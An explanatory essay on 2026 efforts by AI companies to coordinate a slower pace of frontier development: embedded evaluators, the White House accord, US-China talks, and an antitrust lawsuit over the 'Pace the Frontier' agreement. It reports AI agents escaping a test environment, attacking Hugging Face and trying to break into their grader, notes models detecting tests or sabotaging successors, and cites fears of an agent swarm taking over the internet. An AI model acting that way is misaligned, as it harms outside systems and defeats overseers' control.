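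Outsiders can mostly confirm only what companies publish, such as whether a framework has changed or a promised report has appeared. They can't see how hard a company tried to find dangerous abilities, or which launches its managers argued about. Anthropic's 2026 policy provides for more oversight than most, with an anonymous channel for staff to report violations and a yearly third-party review. That review covers whether Anthropic followed its procedures, not whether its models were safe. Independent experts must examine a risk report if it covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has cut significant material from the public version, but Anthropic's own officers and governing bodies decide whether those conditions are met. Since April 2026, one of those bodies, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, can also demand an outside review of a report, though Anthropic may keep that review private.

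## The attempt since mid-2026 to agree on a slower pace

When Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026, it said that a careful company gained little by stopping alone. By the summer it wanted companies to be able to slow down together, and in June it called for an option to slow development in a paper on AI systems that help to build their successors. In July senior employees of several leading AI companies signed a public statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development, according to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. The statement is some evidence that developers would go slower if their rivals did, although it came from employees, not their companies.

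Also in July, about 1,200 of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, escaped from a closed environment where the company was testing their hacking skills. Hundreds attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and tried to break into the system that was grading them. Holland & Knight, a law firm, calls this the first verifiable case of a major laboratory losing control of its own model during a structured test.

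Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, used the July statement's phrase on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that companies had to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, because AI systems were doing more of the work of building the next ones. He also worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents, as badly behaved as OpenAI's, could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

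Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when people were already calling for one, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how a dangerous one might behave. Current models misbehave in ways worth studying, so he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He would still let anyone train models, but companies would take enough time to make each one safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had.

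His plan has three parts, which need not happen in order. Every frontier developer would allow embedded evaluators. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits on the rate of "unchecked" progress. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

Amodei also has a commercial interest in the plan. He wrote that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". An agreement by all companies to hold their positions would benefit a company near the front but not one trying to catch up. That does not make him wrong about the danger, but it is a good reason to look at what each company bound itself to do.

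### What the companies promised

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all replied in agreement the same day. Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development and pledged that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. Musk replied "Dario is right", according to the news agency ANI.

| Part of the plan | Who promised it | What had happened by early December 2026 |
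|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic, then OpenAI | Anthropic admitted a team from METR, and OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors |
| Limits on the rate of progress | Nobody, though all four men endorsed slowing down | The companies signed a White House accord that contains no such limit |
| Coordination with authoritarian governments | Not something a company can promise | The United States and China agreed to hold talks and to warn each other of serious incidents |

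Outsiders can check whether evaluators have arrived, so they would know if Anthropic or OpenAI broke that promise. The endorsement of slowing down included no figure or date that a company could fail to meet. According to Holland & Knight, companies could limit the compute they use, how they structure their training runs, or how far they let AI improve AI. They could also agree on checkpoints, so that a model able to break into computers at a certain success rate would have to pass agreed safety tests before its developer went further. These limits work quite differently, and favouring a slower pace in general does not commit anyone to a particular one.

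### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside testers have usually examined a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why that is too late. A model can do serious damage while only its developer is using it, for example by sabotaging its successor. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy of the model. Some models can also tell when someone is testing them. Apollo points out that no test of a finished model could have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, so it stood to gain from the argument, but the example is strong.

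Anthropic's first choice of evaluator was Accenture, a consulting firm. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, the two had run a joint business group since the previous December, and Anthropic would pay for the evaluation directly. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody should assess a laboratory while doing other significant business with it. Accountants faced the same objection when they sold consulting services to companies whose books they audited. Anthropic acknowledged that nobody had settled the standards for evaluators' access, reporting and funding.

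METR's arrangement addresses more of the objection. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company laptops, office space and access to roughly the same internal tools as its own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publish its findings without approval, which matters because a company that controls publication can hide a bad result without interfering in the investigation. Anthropic may ask METR to remove only certain kinds of information, including customer data, legally privileged material and some details of how its models are built. METR may then say publicly what kind of information it removed and whether it thinks the removal was justified, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

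Anthropic has set up three levels of outside assessment, and in October METR was the only evaluator at the top level. Evaluators at the lowest level do narrow reviews and need permission to publish, while those at the middle level see more and can publish without permission. So a company that says it has "outside evaluators" could mean very different things.

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators station inside banks. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, one of several security specialists quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, thinks the comparison counts against Anthropic, because large banks get whole teams of examiners with decades of experience. He argues that six people would spend most of their time keeping up with the paperwork and leave some things unreviewed. John Strand of Black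 Hills Information Security was delighted by the news and hoped the practice would become standard. Both can be right, since six people may well find things that nobody outside would have found and still miss a great deal. Bank examiners also have legal powers, whereas Anthropic admits its evaluators voluntarily and can presumably end their access when it wants.

OpenAI moved more slowly. On 16 November it signed agreements with four independent assessors, including Apollo and METR. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026), who blogs as thezvi, praised the choice of assessors but judged that the arrangement fell short of the employee-level access Altman had pledged. He hoped this first phase would lead to fuller access. OpenAI said it was keeping its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. The accord commits companies to less than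 Altman pledged, so a company can comply with it without keeping the stronger promise.

Evaluators could make it easier for companies to agree on a limit to the pace of progress, though they do not slow anyone down themselves and have no such limit to check yet. Some of Anthropic's current promises depend on how careful its rivals are, and it expects that it will often be unable to tell. If METR worked inside every frontier company and published what it found, Anthropic would have much better evidence. In November, OpenAI released figures on how its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, had changed over time. Mowshowitz called this an excellent sign. If every company regularly published such figures, outsiders could at least see whether progress was speeding up, but companies could not easily base a limit on them without agreeing that perplexity was the right thing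 to measure.

### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI in general.) Each company that trains and deploys frontier models agreed to four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially around hacking and biological and chemical threats
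- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an external auditor or evaluator that checks them independently
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these and makes sure that the company fixes any problems

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

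The accord covers companies' controls but does not limit how fast they develop AI. A company could set up all four layers, pass every audit and double the size of its training runs the next month. The accord also carries no legal penalty and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. As Kumari notes in *US AI accord*, it does not appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method, so two companies could both comply while their auditors checked different things in different ways.

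The signatories left open the possibility of legislation, writing that as the technology develops "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", in the text quoted by The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the accord a significant positive step because the head of every major American laboratory had committed to audits and reviews. Meta and Nvidia had not been part of the exchange on 12 September, so the accord included more companies than the discussion of pacing had. It also required less of them, and agreements that require less tend to attract more signatories.

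On 3 December officials met the companies again, and the White House announced some dates.

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls that watch how models behave |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for their controls in place |
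| 31 January 2027 | "Aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

These dates make the accord easier to check, because outsiders can ask each company in January who its auditor is. But the companies will only "aim" to hold the board meeting, in the White House wording given by CNA (2026). According to the statement as quoted by the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), they commit to announce a timetable for technical controls by the end of the year, not to have the controls working by then. The auditors may also be in place a month before the internal standards they are supposed to check. And since each company sets its own standards, an auditor could truthfully report that a company had met a very low one.

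### Washington, Beijing and the people who want more

Trump has refused to slow down. He dismissed claims that AI could take over the world and said that the United States could not allow China to take the lead. In September he told reporters that he was reluctant to add guardrails for the same reason. The argument about China is the serious one, because an American slowdown might add little safety if Chinese companies carry on at full speed, and a less careful country might reach the most dangerous systems first.

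Amodei wants the United States to keep its lead and also to gain a year or two, but those aims conflict unless China slows down as well. Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. If American companies moved at half speed instead of stopping, China would need twelve months to catch up, but the American companies would have made six months' progress in that time, so they would still have gained only six months. At any reduced speed, the most delay they can gain before China catches up is equal to their lead. Catching up takes longer in Gan's model, but a follower six months behind still catches a stationary leader in a year. Gaining two years, Amodei's upper figure, seems to require either Chinese restraint or much tighter limits on China's access to chips.

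China has its own reasons to object. Under Amodei's plan, companies in democratic countries would first agree among themselves, partly to protect an American lead, and authoritarian governments would join later. A Chinese official could reasonably see that as asking China to accept second place. China would also have to admit foreign inspectors before anyone could verify a limit on its companies, while the current plans for American companies rely on auditors that the companies choose.

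Others think a slower pace is not enough, and Scher and colleagues want a halt instead. If they are right about the danger, a slower approach to superintelligence helps only if, in the time gained, researchers discover how to control it or governments agree on a halt. Amodei is also counting on research, but is much more hopeful that it will succeed.

Another complaint is that companies still supervise themselves. Tom's Guide points out that they have considerable control over what outsiders see, which risks they investigate and what the public learns. Defenders can answer that an auditor with some access is better than none, and that no currently proposed American law would provide more. That is a fair defence of the accord as a first step, but it does not help if companies later cite the accord as a reason why no law is necessary.

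### The talks with China

The US and China agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, described its agenda on 10 November, a week before Trump and Xi Jinping were due to meet in Shenzhen. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of them. The two sides also agreed to set up a direct channel for warning each other about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

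Nothing on that list would slow either country. Bessent said the two would go on competing and should have "no illusions" about their differences. The alert channel could still prevent a dangerous false alarm. If agents escaped from an American laboratory and attacked computers in China, as OpenAI's attacked Hugging Face, Chinese officials would have to decide quickly whether the American government had ordered the attack. A prompt call might persuade them that it had not. But the channel works only if each government is willing to report its own failures, and a government could use it to pass off a deliberate attack as an accident.

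Shared testing methods might help later, because two governments that want to limit what models can do must first agree on how to measure it. Their experts could agree on methods without either country giving up anything. Since Trump opposes a slowdown, this may be about as much as the talks can achieve for now.

### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

Companies that wanted to slow down together would run into American competition law, even if they all meant well. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains trade, so courts read the Act as forbidding only unreasonable restraints. The offence requires at least two parties, so Anthropic could stop training models for a year on its own without breaking Section 1, but might break it by agreeing with Google to both stop for a month.

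An agreement to slow down can look like a restriction of output. When rival manufacturers agree to make fewer goods, customers pay more or go without. AI companies compete by offering better models sooner, so delaying those models could harm customers even though the companies would probably still have enough chatbot replies to sell. Suppose four companies each planned to release a better model in March and agreed to wait until June. A subscriber who pays $20 a month would spend another $60 on the old model. Holland & Knight warn that a court could treat an agreement on the pace or quality of a product much like an agreement on its quantity.

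Courts judge restraints in one of two ways. Some kinds of agreement are **per se illegal**, meaning a court condemns them without asking what effect they had, so the companies cannot defend them by showing that they did some good. The usual examples are price fixing, dividing up markets, rigging bids and plain restrictions of output. For other agreements, courts apply the **rule of reason**. They look at the nature of the restraint, its history and the reasons for it, then weigh the benefits to competition against the harm. Courts are more likely to use the rule of reason if the restraint is part of a genuine joint project.

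The choice between them may decide the case. Holland & Knight think a safety argument is unlikely to save an agreement that a court sees as a bare restriction of output. They contrast a promise to slow development collectively with a promise to invest in safety research together while each company sets its own timetable. The second promise is much safer legally, but it doesn't commit the companies to slowing down.

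Two Supreme Court cases show that a good cause may do little to justify an agreement between competitors. American engineers once had a professional rule against competing on price, which they defended by arguing that cheap engineering would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court rejected that defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), holding that the rule of reason does not allow competitors to argue that competition itself is dangerous. In a 1990 case, lawyers in Washington, D.C., had jointly refused to represent poor defendants until the city paid them more. They argued that better pay would mean better representation, but the Court held that the boycott was per se illegal.

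AI companies could argue that their case is different. Judges usually reserve per se treatment for kinds of agreement they know well, and an agreement to test dangerous models more slowly would be new to them. The companies could also argue that shared safety rules help competition, because customers buy more of a product they trust. That argument supports a common test for hacking ability better than it supports a limit on how fast models may improve.

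Congress has given joint research some protection from antitrust law through the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, though Holland & Knight call the protection partial. Courts must apply the rule of reason to qualifying research ventures. Someone who wins an antitrust suit can normally recover three times the damage suffered, but a venture that has notified the government in advance owes only the actual damage. A later amendment extended similar protection to organisations that develop standards. Four companies could probably use the Act to run a joint safety laboratory, but they would have trouble using it to slow down, because its definition of a research venture mostly excludes agreements that restrict members' other research.

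The law therefore conflicts with much of what game theorists recommend, and the firms in Green and Porter's model were a cartel. A company that makes a conditional commitment, such as "we will slow down if you do", may be inviting its rivals to make an illegal agreement. To keep the agreement going, the companies would need a clear limit, a way to see who exceeded it and a punishment for doing so, and lawyers would look for the same features to prove that a cartel exists.

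### The lawsuit

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in northern California. They want to represent subscribers across the country. They claim that the companies made an illegal agreement, mostly on 12 September, and that slower progress will make subscriptions less valuable. They cite the July statement as earlier evidence of coordination.

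The plaintiffs object to the companies deciding together to slow down for safety, but not to each company deciding to do so by itself. They argue in the complaint, as quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, that the law does not let rivals "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". This argument closely follows the engineers' case. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said AI could "kill us all" if the most powerful companies control safety through self-serving private agreements.

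The plaintiffs first have to prove that an agreement existed. It need not be written or secret, but each company must have committed itself to a common plan. The suit accuses the companies of "publicly agreeing" to pace the frontier, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. The public replies help the plaintiffs, since cartel members seldom announce that they agree. But the replies don't make clear what the companies had agreed to do. Altman promised evaluators, but evaluators do not limit output. Musk's three-word reply could mean that he would slow down, or only that he shared Amodei's fears.

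Both sides can cite Amodei's essay. He plainly wanted the industry to slow down together, but he also wrote that some forms of coordination would need government support, and he asked for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". People who had already made a deal would have less reason to ask permission to discuss one. The July statement is even weaker evidence of a deal, because its signatories were asking the government to act. American courts generally do not punish competitors for lobbying together, even when the law they want would reduce competition.

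The plaintiffs could also point to what the companies did afterwards. A memory-chip case in the same court shows how that can work. Buyers accused Samsung, SK hynix and Micron of jointly cutting production of ordinary computer memory. The chipmakers replied that each had made a sensible decision of its own while watching its rivals. An appeals court accepted a similar argument in 2022, when it upheld the dismissal of a similar case. But in November 2026 Judge Noël Wise let the new case proceed. The buyers alleged that the chipmakers had cut production at the same time, moved together into a different kind of memory and made similar choices about which older products to drop. Wise compared the chipmakers to "hawks flying in formation", which hawks do not ordinarily do, as reported in The Vanguard USA's *DRAM Antitrust Suit vs Samsung, SK hynix, Micron Moves Ahead* (2026).

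In the memory case the plaintiffs point to similar conduct and ask the court to infer an agreement. The AI plaintiffs have public statements of agreement but would need to show that the companies slowed down because of them. OpenAI paused some training during the summer, but this was after the Hugging Face attack and before Amodei's essay, so it had a reason of its own. The plaintiffs would also have to estimate how much faster the models would have improved otherwise. If the court found the agreement per se illegal, they would not have to prove that it harmed competition in general, but they would still have to show that they lost something themselves to collect damages.

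SpaceXAI tried to separate its case from the others and move it to private arbitration. The plaintiffs opposed both on 27 October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). By 16 November the judge had refused to separate the case, which kept the four companies together (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). The ruling did not decide whether they had broken the law.

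The suit may affect the companies even if it fails. Their lawyers now have a concrete reason to tell them not to discuss timetables with each other, and to be careful about praising a rival's plan to slow down. The companies also have to be careful at the regular meetings on safety standards that the accord calls for.

### Ways to slow down lawfully

| Way forward | Could it slow development? | Would it protect companies from private lawsuits? | Would it bind a company that refuses? |
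|---|---|---|---|
| Each company decides alone | One company at a time | Yes, if the decisions are really independent | No |
| Shared safety standards without speed limits | Indirectly, if the tests take time | Not fully, but courts would probably weigh the benefits | No |
| Guidance from competition agencies | Only if companies trust it enough to act | No | No |
| Exemption passed by Congress | Yes | Yes, within its terms | No |
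| Regulation of every frontier developer | Yes | Mostly, since obeying a law is not an agreement between rivals | Yes |

The plaintiffs accept decisions that a company makes independently, such as Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. These decisions have the same weakness that led Anthropic to drop its pledge to pause. A company that pauses could still publish its reasons and test results and hope that others reach the same conclusion, but it should avoid saying that it will resume unless they follow.

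Shared standards would go further. If every company had to show that a model would not attack outside computers before using it to build the next one, careless companies would have to spend the time on testing that careful ones already do. Such a standard would slow development only as a side effect. But companies could abuse it by agreeing on a test so long or expensive that a small competitor could not complete it, or by requiring a six-month trial when two weeks would do. A court would then have reason to suspect that the delay was the purpose.

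The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a group of antitrust experts whether safety cooperation between AI companies needs special protection. Its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) publishes their answers anonymously. Most opposed an exemption, though many would welcome guidance. They argued that courts can already tell a narrow safety measure from a cartel under the rule of reason, and that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Several doubted that Congress would write an exemption well, or feared that the technology would soon make one obsolete. One thought that a standard-setting organisation could handle such cooperation under existing law.

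One of the experts raised a strong objection to leaving the matter to existing law. If safety really does require less competition, a court would have to weigh the lost competition against a benefit of another kind, which the engineers' case arguably forbids. The expert also thought that the task was beyond the agencies' remit and expertise, and feared that accepting safety as a justification could lead to accepting many other social goals. The expert preferred guidance to an exemption, because an agency can change its guidance more easily than Congress can change a law.

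The Justice Department can state in a business review letter whether it intends to challenge a planned agreement, and the Federal Trade Commission can give an advisory opinion. Neither form of guidance prevents customers from suing. The plaintiffs in the California case are customers, and they could have brought the same claims even if both agencies had approved of everything Amodei wrote. The "narrow waiver" he asked for would therefore protect companies fully only if Congress passed it.

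Whether companies need an exemption therefore depends on what they want to agree on. The experts who oppose an exemption are probably right about embedded evaluators, shared research and reasonable test standards. But companies that agreed to an explicit limit on the rate of progress would be restricting competition on purpose. The courts might refuse to hear the safety argument, and triple damages across millions of subscribers could be enormous. A careful lawyer seems unlikely to approve such a limit on the basis of an agency's letter. Holland & Knight, a law firm that advises companies on such risks, considers government involvement and possibly new legislation important.

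Even with an exemption, a company that expected to gain by staying out of an agreement could do so, and the others might then decide not to go ahead. Regulation would bind that company too. One of the Chamber's experts thought that rules made in advance were the best policy because the major developers had shown that their incentives did not lead them to avoid the risks on their own. There is a precedent for regulating instead of granting an exemption. Congress banned broadcast cigarette advertising when tobacco companies wanted antitrust protection. But the ban seems to have suited those companies, so a law that binds everyone will not necessarily benefit the public most.

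Trump's opposition makes such a law unlikely soon, and Congress may be too slow anyway. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares AI and political institutions to the hobbits and Treebeard in *The Lord of the Rings*, where the hobbits urgently need help from a tree that takes a day to say hello. The cigarette ban took effect more than a year after the companies made their offer, while Amodei feared that a swarm of agents might take over the internet within six to twelve months.
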